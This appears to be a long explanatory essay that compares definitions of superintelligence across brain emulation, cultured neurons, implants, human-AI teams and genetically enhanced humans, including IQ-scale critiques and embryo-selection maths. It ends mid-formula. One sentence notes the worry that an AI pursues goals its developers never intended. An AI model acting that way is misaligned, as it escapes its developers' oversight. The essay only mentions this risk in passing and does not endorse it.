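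### Emulation: complete maps of flies, fragments of humans

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary model is therefore artificial by all three tests.

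To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, known as a connectome. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) presents one for the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with 166,691 neurons. Imaging the tissue took seven electron microscopes 13 months, and correcting the software's tracing took an estimated 44 person-years. The map is still incomplete at the finest level, since only 40.1% of the synaptic connections have both sides traced to a neuron that someone has checked.

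Human brain mapping is far behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the nearly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost almost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

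A connectome also lacks much of what a working model needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to guess these or fit them to other data. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) took the simplest approach, giving every neuron in a fly's brain the same properties and basing the strength of each connection on the number of synapses. The model still correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which a fly needs to extend its mouthparts towards it.

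In March 2026 the company Eon Systems used that model to control a simulated body. Andregg (2026) claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described it as "still very much a work-in-progress".

*The digital sphinx* challenged the claim by connecting a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. After training, the combination also moved like a fly. This is a strong objection because it means that lifelike movement can come from training rather than the fly's own wiring. Mineault makes a similar complaint about a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026 in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. The creator of one demonstration acknowledged that its fly had learned a single track of a rhythm game and could not play others.

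Leaving the connectome untrained avoids much of this problem. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's connectome, kept the settings of the 2024 model and placed it in a simulated body. As the simulated fly foraged, dopamine signals weakened certain synapses, and it began to turn away from an odour. This is better evidence that the wiring itself contributes to behaviour.

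*The cyborg fly* (2026) substituted engineered parts for the ones that move the fly's simulated body. The fly's reflexes still worked, but its coordination needed "stand-ins".

Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to do more than pass a few behavioural tests. They also consider how accurately it represents features such as cell types, changes in synapses and the chemicals that regulate brain activity. No model they reviewed scored highly on everything. They expect recording every neuron's activity in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to learn in small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Until that works, falling connectome prices are weak evidence about when a human emulation will arrive.

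### Neurons in a dish

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom named cultured brain tissue as a possible superintelligence, and small systems built from such tissue now exist. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and their collaborators reported that cultures of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons, whose activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss, and their play improved within minutes. In 2025 the company launched a commercial device that houses living neurons on a chip.

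A human brain has over 100,000 times as many neurons as those cultures, and it has a structure that they lack. Pong is also a single narrow task, so the result is little help in predicting when a culture could outperform people in virtually all domains.

Such a culture would escape at least one human limit, because it would not have to fit inside a skull. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of about 113 litres, roughly 80 times that of a human brain. By Bostrom's reasoning, tissue of that size could still pass signals across and back within 10 milliseconds. Size alone would not keep the tissue alive or give it a useful structure. The culture would still have the slow components of a brain, and nobody could copy it. If it became superintelligent, an artificial-only definition based on substrate would exclude it, even though it would be a manufactured product with an owner.

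### Implants

Current brain implants mostly restore lost abilities. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on an implant for a man who had lost most of his speech to motor neuron disease. A computer turned his brain signals into a synthetic voice almost instantly. Listeners understood nearly 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke unaided. Even with the implant, he could not speak as well as a healthy person.

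In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that enhancing a healthy person would be much harder than treating a patient. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A patient with a severe disability may accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit that ordinary devices could not provide. Bostrom thought a computer outside the body could provide most of the likely benefits.

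A faster connection between brain and computer would not remove the bottleneck in the brain's own processing. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. An implant that upgraded all the necessary parts would be a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom regarded as another name for AGI, and anyone who could build one would have no reason to implant it.

The argument about bandwidth is weaker for output than for input. People speak and type far more slowly than they take in visual information, so an implant that read intended words or movements directly could help them express their thoughts faster, but it would not make them think faster. Bostrom's point about the whole brain prosthesis seems stronger, because it applies even if surgery becomes safe and connections become fast.

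Implants are also hard to classify by substrate. Sotala describes a proposal for "exocortices", implants that would gradually take over the functions of the cortex. A person with one small implant is clearly biological, and someone whose whole cortex had been replaced would be largely artificial, but nothing marks the point where one becomes the other. One could instead ask where the extra ability comes from. If the device could do the same work after being removed, the person would be carrying an artificial superintelligence rather than becoming a biological one.

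### When does a team's success belong to the machine?

The same test works for people who use AI without surgery. Let $H$ be the performance of the people alone, $A$ that of the AI alone, and $T$ that of the team. The AI adds $T - H$, and the people add $T - A$.

Suppose a group of people scores 40 on a very broad test, an AI scores 50, and together they score 80. The AI adds 40 points and the people add 30, so the combined score depends heavily on both. A few years later, a better AI scores 95 alone and 96 with the same people, who now add only one point. Chess has changed in a similar way. In the 2000s, competent players with ordinary computers could beat both grandmasters and stronger computers, but chess programs are now so good that a human partner adds little.

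Under an artificial-only definition, the AI's share of the credit doesn't matter. If the threshold for superintelligence is 75, the first team passes it, but its AI alone does not, even though the AI contributes more than the people do. ASI arrives only when $A$ reaches the threshold. An any-intellect definition that accepts teams could give an earlier date, when $T$ reaches the threshold.

The gap between the dates for AI alone and for a human-AI team depends on how uneven the AI's abilities are. A commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a team of humans and steadily improving AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first accepted this, but argued that an AI alone would have serious weaknesses that people could cover. An AI that was weak in too many domains would not meet Bostrom's definition by itself, but it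 might with the help of a few people who were good at those tasks.

Genewein and colleagues consider a stricter test, under which an AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They reject it, partly because people might still add something long after the AI had surpassed them. In their example, people who could raise the AI's score from 95 to 105 would delay the arrival of ASI, even though the AI alone was already far above the threshold.

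If people get credit for everything they do with tools, no machine could ever surpass humanity. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could then match an artificial superintelligence at any task by first building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this, a judge has to specify which tools the human comparison group may use, and test the AI without human help.

"Without human help" also needs a definition. Giving the AI a task should not count as help, because a human candidate would need a task too. Breaking the task into manageable steps, noticing that the AI has gone wrong and choosing the best of twenty answers should count, because each requires some of the ability that the test is meant to measure. If people do these things, the result should be credited to them and the AI together.

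## Does a genetically enhanced human count as a superintelligence?

A genetically enhanced human is a person whose genome someone has selected or edited to raise their intelligence. Such a person is easier to assess than a human-AI team because all the thinking happens in one brain, so nobody has to separate the person's contribution from an AI's. But whether they could meet the definition of superintelligence is a separate question from whether a forecast should count them. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition but forecasts only machines can agree that an enhanced human could qualify and still exclude them from the forecast.

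Bostrom's definition covers any intellect, so a genetically enhanced human could qualify. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, an introduction for the general public, says in a footnote that the word usually refers to AI but could also apply to a human if technology raised their intelligence far enough. The EA Forum's topic page on superintelligence likewise includes biological entities created through genetic engineering. Both sources describe what the word means, without showing that anyone could reach the threshold.

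In the Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that an ideal combination of existing DNA variants could produce a person far more capable than any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He imagines someone with nearly perfect recall who can follow several trains of thought at once.

Hsu also argues that an enhanced person would improve in many domains together if genetic changes raised whatever different mental abilities share. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and a study of over 100,000 ninth-graders found this pattern across mathematical, verbal and spatial skills. But this evidence comes from ordinary people, and the pattern might weaken far outside the ordinary range.

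To gauge how far enhanced humans might surpass ordinary ones, Hsu borrows a scale from the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who ranked theorists so that each class had ten times the impact of the class below. Landau long placed himself at 2.5 and Einstein at 0.5, a hundredfold difference. Hsu thinks the scale could extend well past Einstein. A physicist with a hundred times Einstein's impact would surely count as greatly exceeding human performance in physics, but the scale reflects only Landau's opinion and covers only physics.

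### The ultraintelligent person

A commenter on *SRG 4* applied Good's argument for an intelligence explosion to people, reasoning that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same. One reader thought the argument worked, with the same caveats as Good's original.

Another reader imagined an ultraintelligent wasp, far better than other wasps at everything wasps do. It still could not build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence. Similarly, someone could be by far the best geneticist alive and still fail to produce anyone more capable than herself. The objection also applies to Good's machine, but engineers in the 1960s were already improving computers from one model to the next, while geneticists had no comparable record of improving human intelligence.

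The argument also does not establish how quickly intelligence would increase. If each generation needs 25 years to grow up, train and design the next, four generations take a century. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expected gains passed down through generations to accumulate over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. That could still transform humanity, but not as suddenly as Good had in mind.

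Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An owner may restrict a machine, but keeping an innocent enhanced human under control would mean something like imprisonment.

### One lifetime and many fields

The ultraintelligent person has to surpass everyone else at all intellectual activities. Another commenter on *SRG 4* objected that one person has too little time and memory to master every field, but accepted that an enhanced person might master any single field better than anyone else, given time to study and practise.

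Suppose an ordinary specialist takes ten years to reach the top of a field, and an enhanced person takes one year. In a fifty-year career she could reach the top of fifty fields, if she did nothing else and forgot nothing. If the definition covers 200 fields, she would have to learn forty times as fast as a specialist to master them all in the same career, and her knowledge of the first fields would be decades old by the time she finished the last.

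How much this objection matters depends on how the judge makes the comparison. Let $s_E(d)$ be the enhanced person's performance in domain $d$, and $s_p(d)$ that of an ordinary person $p$. One reading compares her with other people one at a time:

$$\text{for every } p:\quad s_E(d) \gg s_p(d) \ \text{ in virtually all } d$$

A stricter reading compares her with the best person in each domain:

$$\text{in virtually all } d:\quad s_E(d) \gg \max_p s_p(d)$$

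An enhanced physicist might pass the one-at-a-time test. A leading tax lawyer would beat her at tax law and a leading historian at history, but she could beat each of them at nearly everything else, and "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. The stricter reading counts her losses to all specialists together. She fails it because some specialist would beat her in almost every field she has not studied, which is too many exceptions.

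A judge could instead test her ability to learn. *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more intelligent than any human", and a person can be more intelligent than a tax lawyer without knowing any tax law. Bostrom's 1998 phrase "much smarter" also fits this test fairly well. His 2014 phrase "cognitive performance" fits it less well, because it seems to refer to what the candidate can do now.

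*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even ordinary humans are truly general, and argues that AI should specialise. If humans are not truly general, it is odd to require an enhanced person to have a breadth that no human has had. The commenter on *SRG 4* made a similar point by comparing the requirement to a strict Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation. To pass, the machine needs humanlike ability, but it must also be very good at inventing a consistent life story, which has little to do with the test's purpose.

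This criticism is fair, but a definition that requires breadth still excludes anyone who lacks it. It also favours machines, since developers can train one system on every field at once, while a person has to study them more or less one at a time.

### Could a group qualify instead?

One reply is that enhanced people could divide the fields among themselves. If two hundred of them each mastered one field, the group would have a breadth that no member has. Bostrom's 2014 book allows for collective superintelligence, so someone who uses his definition could argue that such a group counts.

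It is less clear that such a group would be a single intellect. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined several machines exchanging information so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He contrasted them with human committees, which have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech". Enhanced people would presumably still have to talk and write to each other. Pearce is stricter. He thinks a superintelligence needs a unified self, or something that does the same job, and that over a billion separate human minds could never form one subject of experience, however well connected they were.

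A judge should also compare a group of enhanced humans with an equally large group of the best ordinary experts, such as 200 specialists with 200 specialists. If a group only had to beat individuals, many ordinary universities would have a claim to be superintelligent, because they already cover more fields than any individual can. The enhanced group could still win against 200 ordinary experts, but since both groups would have the same breadth, its advantage would have to come from each member being better than the corresponding ordinary expert.

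One critic of a poll about superintelligence argued that a group probably can't produce a better flash of insight than its cleverest member, although it does better when people can work on separate parts of a problem. A group of specialists might therefore outperform ordinary experts at developing a drug but gain little from its size when looking for the key step in a proof.

A group of enhanced people seems able to provide the required breadth, so the specialisation objection does not rule out biological superintelligence altogether. But it does mean that a forecaster has to estimate when a large enough group will exist, rather than when the first enhanced person will reach adulthood. If only five such people finished their training each year, a group of 200 would take 40 years to assemble.

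### Why an IQ score can't settle the matter

The poll *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?*, on the forecasting site Manifold, produced no agreement on an IQ threshold, which would have been a convenient test for whether a person is superintelligent. An IQ of about 200 received 5%, 250 received 6%, 460 received 12% and about 2,280 received 5%, so the numerical options differ by a factor of more than ten. "Equivalent to human IQ" received 13%. The most popular choice, at 41%, was "other" or the highest IQ theoretically possible, with no number given. The poll's creator also called it a market, so the percentages may reflect bets more than considered opinions.

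Several commenters objected that the question makes no sense, because an IQ score is a way of writing a rank. Test designers set the population's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. They find how a person ranks among those tested and convert the rank into a position on a bell curve. If that position is $z$ standard deviations above the average, then

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

Each score therefore corresponds to a degree of rarity:

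| IQ | People at or above this score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 1 in about 32,000 |
| 195 | 1 in about 8 billion |
| 250 | 1 in about $10^{23}$ |
| 300 | 1 in about $10^{40}$ |

The highest-ranking person among 8 billion would have an IQ of about 195, and no rank in the population corresponds to a higher score. The practical limit is much lower, since nobody has tested 8 billion people. Among 2,000 test-takers, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Anything higher relies on extending the curve beyond the people who took the test. Even the poll's author, who defended the use of IQ, acknowledged a debate over whether it can be measured reliably above about 160.

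One commenter asked how anyone could tell an IQ of 300 from one of 250. If two candidates answer every question on a test correctly, they get the same score, even if one is far more capable. Harder questions would separate them, but the results still could not be converted into IQs, because no one in the population would have answered those questions correctly.

Calling an IQ of 200 "double" the average also makes no sense, because the average of 100 is a convention. If the test's designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score about 1,167, which is more than double the average. IQs can't be added together for the same reason. Two average people do not have a combined IQ of 200, just as, in one critic's comparison, two cars tied together do not go twice as fast.

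The poll's author compared IQ to horsepower, which is useful for describing an engine even though the engine contains no horses. But IQ has no underlying unit, whereas horsepower is a unit of physical power, so an engineer can measure 500 horsepower without comparing the engine to 500 horses.

Hsu's article suggests that ideal genomes might produce "IQs of order 1,000", but adds that the scale may have no meaning at that level. The figure expresses the predicted effects of thousands of genetic variants added together, and no test could confirm it. Such a person could still be more capable than anyone who has ever lived, but the figure doesn't measure how much more capable, or at which tasks.

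Within the tested range, IQ predicts achievement even among very gifted people. Hsu describes a long-term study of children who scored in the top 1% on a test closely related to general intelligence. By middle age, the top fifth of this group were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to have a patent and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. However, this evidence can't be extended to scores that nobody has.

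A high IQ score would also not show how broad someone's abilities are. Pearce calls IQ tests "mind-blind" because they disregard the ability to understand other people. Commenters on *SRG 4* pointed out that people with high scores can still make terrible decisions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, rather than a unified capacity. On that view, a single score is a poor test of superintelligence even when its scale is well defined. The problem is worse for AI, because enhanced people would have human brains and so might keep more of the usual pattern of strengths.

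A better approach is to test performance directly. One critic of the poll suggested using win rates in contests, in the style of the Elo ratings used in chess. In that system, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The gap describes how decisively one player beats another, so it can keep its meaning for a candidate that is better than every human. The same critic warned that such contests would be hard to define and might not capture everything people care about. They could still give the margin a unit in domains where there is a clear winner.

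### When enhanced people raise the bar

A definition that requires a superintelligence to surpass "humans" no longer sets a fixed threshold once some humans are enhanced. The *FAQ* and the EA Forum both use the phrase "any human". Under a literal reading, no human can qualify, because nobody is more intelligent than herself. The commenter who came up with the idea of an ultraintelligent person avoided this by writing "any *other* person", but that wording creates a new problem.

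Suppose the best ordinary person scores 100 on a very broad test, and the definition requires a score at least 50% higher than that of any other person. The first enhanced person scores 160 and qualifies. Then a second enhanced person grows up and scores 155. The first now needs 232.5 and no longer qualifies, even though her ability has not changed. Good's definition does not have this problem because it compares machines with people, so a thousand equally capable machines could all be ultraintelligent.

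Enhanced people could also delay the date when an AI counts as superintelligent, by raising the threshold. In the same example, an AI that scores 200 passes the threshold of 150 set by ordinary humans. If the comparison includes the enhanced person who scores 160, the threshold rises to 240 and the AI falls short. A forecaster using a definition that covers only AI must therefore still consider human enhancement, unless the definition fixes which humans the AI is compared with.

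The effect is much smaller if the comparison is with the average person, because one exceptional person is enough to change the maximum but not to move the average much. *SRG 4* gives a hypothetical in which a tenth of the population uses a technology that makes their children 10 IQ points smarter. The average in that generation would rise by only one point on the old scale.

Human scores on intelligence tests have already risen without genetic enhancement, by as much as two standard deviations in some places over about a century, Hsu notes. Where this rise, known as the Flynn effect, was that large, someone average today would have scored in roughly the top 2% at the start of the period. Hsu attributes much of the rise to better conditions, including education; American adults in 1900 had averaged about seven years of school. Although today's average adult is not considered superintelligent,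 a definition that compares candidates with "humans" should say which generation it means.

The simplest solution is to compare every candidate with people who were alive on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, so that a judge does not have to decide who is enhanced. Excluding "enhanced" people from the comparison group instead would require a definition of enhancement. For example, according to a commenter on *SRG 4*, adding iodine to the diet of people who lack it raises their average IQ by about 3 or 4 points, but few would call them enhanced humans.

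If the comparison group is fixed in this way, an enhanced person could in principle meet Bostrom's definition, most plausibly on the reading that compares people one at a time or tests their ability to learn. On the stricter reading, which compares the candidate with the best specialist in each field, only a group has much chance. Whether either could reach the required margin depends on how much genetic methods can raise cognitive ability.

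### Reasons to count them

People care about superintelligence mainly because of what it could do. If enhanced scientists cured ageing, designed a new weapon or built a far better AI, the consequences would be as real as if a machine had done so. According to the EA Forum page, superintelligence matters because the development of agents much smarter than us would arguably be the most significant event in human history. That reason applies to biological agents as well as machines.

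Enhanced people matter most in futures where AI progress stalls. Good wrote in 1962 that it was "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there was one, he thought the main hope for explosive progress in the sciences and arts would lie with "specially bred men and women", though the ceiling might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem. A forecaster who asks only about machines could therefore overlook enhanced people both as a rival to AI and as a possible cause of its later success.

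Pearce makes the most ambitious case for the biological route. He expects that later this century "biohackers" will edit their own genes as adults, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. They would start with one gene at a time and eventually edit hundreds together. They would use AI to simulate the results, and each improvement in their intelligence would help them find the next. Pearce considers the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence too simple, because he expects people to merge their enhanced brains with AI tools. If he is right, a forecast that counts only artificial superintelligence would omit much of what matters, or leave a judge with many mixed cases to classify.

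Pearce himself describes several serious obstacles to this route. Proper trials of radical enhancement would take decades, because people live so long. Almost everyone is genetically unique, so it is hard to know whether an edit that helped one person would help another. He expects most formal proposals to fail to win approval from ethics committees and regulators, which is partly why he looks to people who experiment on themselves. Edits can also have harmful side effects, as in his example of mice with extra copies of a gene for a certain brain receptor, which learned better but became more sensitive to pain. A second edit to correct that sensitivity might itself need correcting with a third.

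Pearce also reverses the usual definition, which counts only artificial systems, because he doubts that digital computers can be superintelligent at all. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" requires the reasoning ability that IQ tests measure, an understanding of other minds, and the ability to explore many kinds of conscious experience. He argues that digital computers have no experiences, so they can't investigate a basic feature of the world. He links this to a quantum theory of the mind that he acknowledges is not mainstream. He says it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether robots could ever match people at modelling the world and other minds.

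His exclusion of computers does not follow from Bostrom's definition. Even if a machine could never know what pain feels like, "virtually all domains" might allow that exception. The lack of conscious experience would matter more if it made the machine bad at persuading, teaching or negotiating with people, but a judge can test those skills without deciding whether the machine is conscious.

The argument for counting enhanced people requires only some chance that they reach superintelligence before AI does. It does not depend on Pearce's theory of consciousness or his optimism about self-editing.

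### Reasons to leave them out

The argument from capability puts the first enhanced genius in the same category as an AI running as many copies, so a forecaster who uses it treats a small event and an enormous one as equivalent. The effect on the world depends on the total amount of superhuman work done, and one enhanced person can do only a little of it. Suppose a person who works 2,000 hours a year is as capable as an AI. If the AI's owner runs a thousand copies day and night at the same speed as the person, they work 8.76 million hours a year, as much as 4,380 such people. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* compares an advanced AI to a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses that share information instantly.

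Enhanced people would also give more warning, because parents, teachers and governments could see a child's unusual ability developing long before the child did any research. Pearce's self-editing adults would give less warning, but they would still need time to learn. A company could train a new AI and put it to work much faster. Someone planning from a forecast that combines the two can't tell how much warning to expect.

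Enhanced humans and AI also pose different dangers. A central worry about AI is that it will pursue goals its developers never intended. An enhanced person would presumably have recognisably human motives, but those could also be dangerous. Pearce thinks that unmodified human nature is the biggest threat to the future of conscious life, and notes that men killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. On *SRG 4*, one commenter hoped that greatly enhanced people could solve problems that threaten humanity's survival, and another replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. Neither comment helps much in judging whether an AI company's safeguards will work.

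The policy choices for AI and for enhanced humans have little in common. A government can require a company to test an AI, restrict its use or switch it off. An enhanced person has the same rights as anyone else, so most policy decisions come before birth and concern parents, doctors and fertility clinics. Hsu expects rich people to get access first, travelling abroad if their own country forbids the procedures. He believes many countries will eventually offer voluntary genetic engineering through their national health systems, and says the alternative would be inequality "of a kind never before experienced".

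### Matching the definition to the purpose

Whether to count enhanced humans depends on what the forecast is for. An official deciding when AI companies need stronger safeguards should use an artificial-only definition. If the chance of enhanced humans brought the date forward by five years, introducing AI safeguards sooner would not address the cause. The same definition suits anyone comparing a forecast with other people's dates for ASI, since those dates are about machines.

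A philosopher or long-term planner who wants to know when today's humans will stop being the most capable thinkers on Earth should count any kind of mind, whether biological or artificial. They should compare those minds with people alive on a fixed date, because otherwise the standard would include the enhanced humans who overtake us.

Someone who funds research might want to know when discoveries will come much faster than they do now. Enhanced scientists belong in that forecast too, but the threshold should be total scientific output, because a single person who surpassed Einstein might transform one field but barely change the overall pace of science.

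A health ministry considering rules for genetic enhancement needs a forecast about enhanced humans alone, and superintelligence is probably too high a threshold for that forecast. Hsu expects smaller improvements to matter much sooner, for example by making the difference between a child struggling at school and completing a good degree. If only wealthy families could afford these improvements, the ministry would face serious inequality long before anyone qualified as a superintelligence.

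## How far could genetic methods raise human intelligence, and how soon?

An enhanced human can meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only if some method raises human intelligence far enough. Parents can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence, but the gains are small. Repeated embryo selection in the laboratory and large-scale gene editing might produce much larger gains, but neither works in humans yet.

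Embryo selection means choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by their genomes. It relies on a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. To build a score for intelligence, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average result.

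A doctor collects eggs from a woman, and the clinic fertilises them. After a few days, the clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and sends them to a laboratory, which reads their DNA. A company then calculates the scores and ranks the embryos. The clinic implants the top-ranked embryo first and moves down the list if the pregnancy fails. Live Science (2026) names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer polygenic selection. Some parents pay up to $50,000 for services that include IQ screening, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine.

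### Why a thousand embryos are not much better than a hundred

The average gain from implanting the top-ranked of $n$ embryos, rather than a random one, is

$$\text{expected gain} = k(n) \times \sigma$$

Here $k(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among sibling embryos. If the embryos' predictions are nearly the same, the clinic's choice hardly matters.

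Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, used a $\sigma$ of 7.5 IQ points. Their table of gains follows directly from the formula:

| Embryos | $k(n)$ | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of 10 embryos gains 11.5 points. Adding 90 more embryos raises the gain by 7.3 points, and another 900 raise it by only 5.5. The chance that a new embryo beats all the earlier ones falls from 1 in 2 for the second to 1 in 1,000 for the thousandth, and if the thousandth does win, it will probably be by very little. Even a million embryos would raise the total gain to only about 36 points.

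Real clinics have far fewer embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, puts the median at around five per IVF patient. The chosen embryo may also not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best score available in 2016, choosing one of ten embryos would in theory have gained about 3 IQ points. After allowing for the number of eggs and the losses in two real groups of patients, the estimate fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

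### How well scores predict differences between siblings

The value of $\sigma$ depends on how accurate the score is. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score explains through direct genetic effects, meaning effects of a person's own genes. About half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings, so

$$\sigma = 15\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. A $\sigma$ of 7.5 therefore requires a score that explains 50% of the variation. No existing score is close to that.

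Many scores also work better among strangers than among siblings. A variant that is common in wealthy families will correlate with high test results even if it has no effect on the brain. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same home, so comparing them removes most of this error. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that sibling comparisons matter especially for embryo companies, because they sell comparisons of genomes from one family. UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine reports that a score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated people but only about 5% among siblings.

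The geneticist Sasha Gusev is sceptical of embryo selection for intelligence. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he used a large study of siblings to estimate that polygenic scores of the usual kind could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. The published score he considered explained 4.9%. In his simulation of 100,000 families, using a score at the 14% ceiling to choose among ten embryos gained only 6 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues also calculated limited gains for continuous traits in 2019 and confirmed their calculations with data from large families.

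Gusev notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. A couple could therefore never tell from their child's scores whether selection had worked. Across a population, though, this noise averages out, and a real gain of 6 points would remain.

A company that sells embryo tests has since published a stronger result. It built its score mainly from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings whose data it had not used. A difference of one standard deviation in the score predicted a difference on a short reasoning test of 0.406 standard deviations among unrelated people and 0.355 between siblings, so the score kept most of its predictive power within families.

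Squaring 0.355 gives an $R^2$ of 12.6%, just under Gusev's ceiling. But the reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so it measures intelligence imprecisely. To correct for this, the company divided 0.355 by the square root of 0.607, the test's reliability, and got 0.456. Combining this with a smaller sample of American children gives 0.448, or an $R^2$ of 20%.

The corrected figure is above the 14% ceiling, but the two estimates may not conflict, because the ceiling also came from noisy test results. The correction makes sense in principle, because an embryo's genes affect ability itself and not just performance on a short test. But it depends on an estimate of the test's reliability, and would be smaller if the test were more reliable than estimated.

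Outsiders also can't check the main accuracy figure, because the company withheld details of how it built the score. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company supplied them. The editors acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the predictions, but published the paper anyway. The company repeated its analysis with a score built from public data and reports that its broader conclusions held.

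Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, found a much larger drop within families. They used older public scores to study 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins from childhood to early adulthood. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from effects between families, which socioeconomic status largely explained. Part of the disagreement could come from the samples. If UK Biobank's volunteers have more similar backgrounds than the families in the twin study, a score has less family background to pick up.

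The table gives the average gain from choosing the best of ten embryos under each estimate. The second row assumes that the company's corrected figure for unrelated people, 0.521, would halve within families.

| Score | $R^2$ | $\sigma$ in IQ points | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older published score | 4.9% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Company's score, if half its effect disappears within families | 6.8% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
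| Company's score, uncorrected | 12.6% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Ceiling estimated from siblings | 14% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Company's score, corrected for test noise | 20% | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Score assumed in the 2014 table | 50% | 7.5 | 11.5 |

So a reasonable estimate for a couple with ten healthy embryos is a gain of 4 to 7 points. The gain would be smaller for many couples without European ancestry, because the company built its score from data on people of European descent. In its American sample, the score had 66% of its usual effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the East Asian group included only 136 people.

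Improving the scores brings diminishing returns, because the gain rises with the square root of $R^2$. Doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance. Even with 1,000 embryos, the company's corrected figure implies a gain of about 15 points. That could matter a great deal to a child, but the average result would not be a superintelligence.

### Many generations in a dish

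Iterated embryo selection is a proposed way around this limit by repeating the selection before anyone is born. A laboratory would turn cells from several donors into stem cells, and those into eggs and sperm. It would fertilise the eggs, score the embryos and keep the best. It would then derive stem cells from the chosen embryos, make eggs and sperm from them, and cross these to produce the next generation. After perhaps a dozen rounds, a clinic would implant one of the final embryos.

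Selecting over several rounds can raise intelligence much more than choosing from one large batch. With the company's corrected $\sigma$ of 4.8 points, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos gains about 15 points. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten would gain 73 points, if each round works as well as the first. The later rounds can combine favourable variants that could not all occur together in any one couple's embryos.

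Later rounds would probably work less well, because selection uses up variation. Suppose $\sigma$ shrinks by 10% each round. The total gain after $m$ rounds is then

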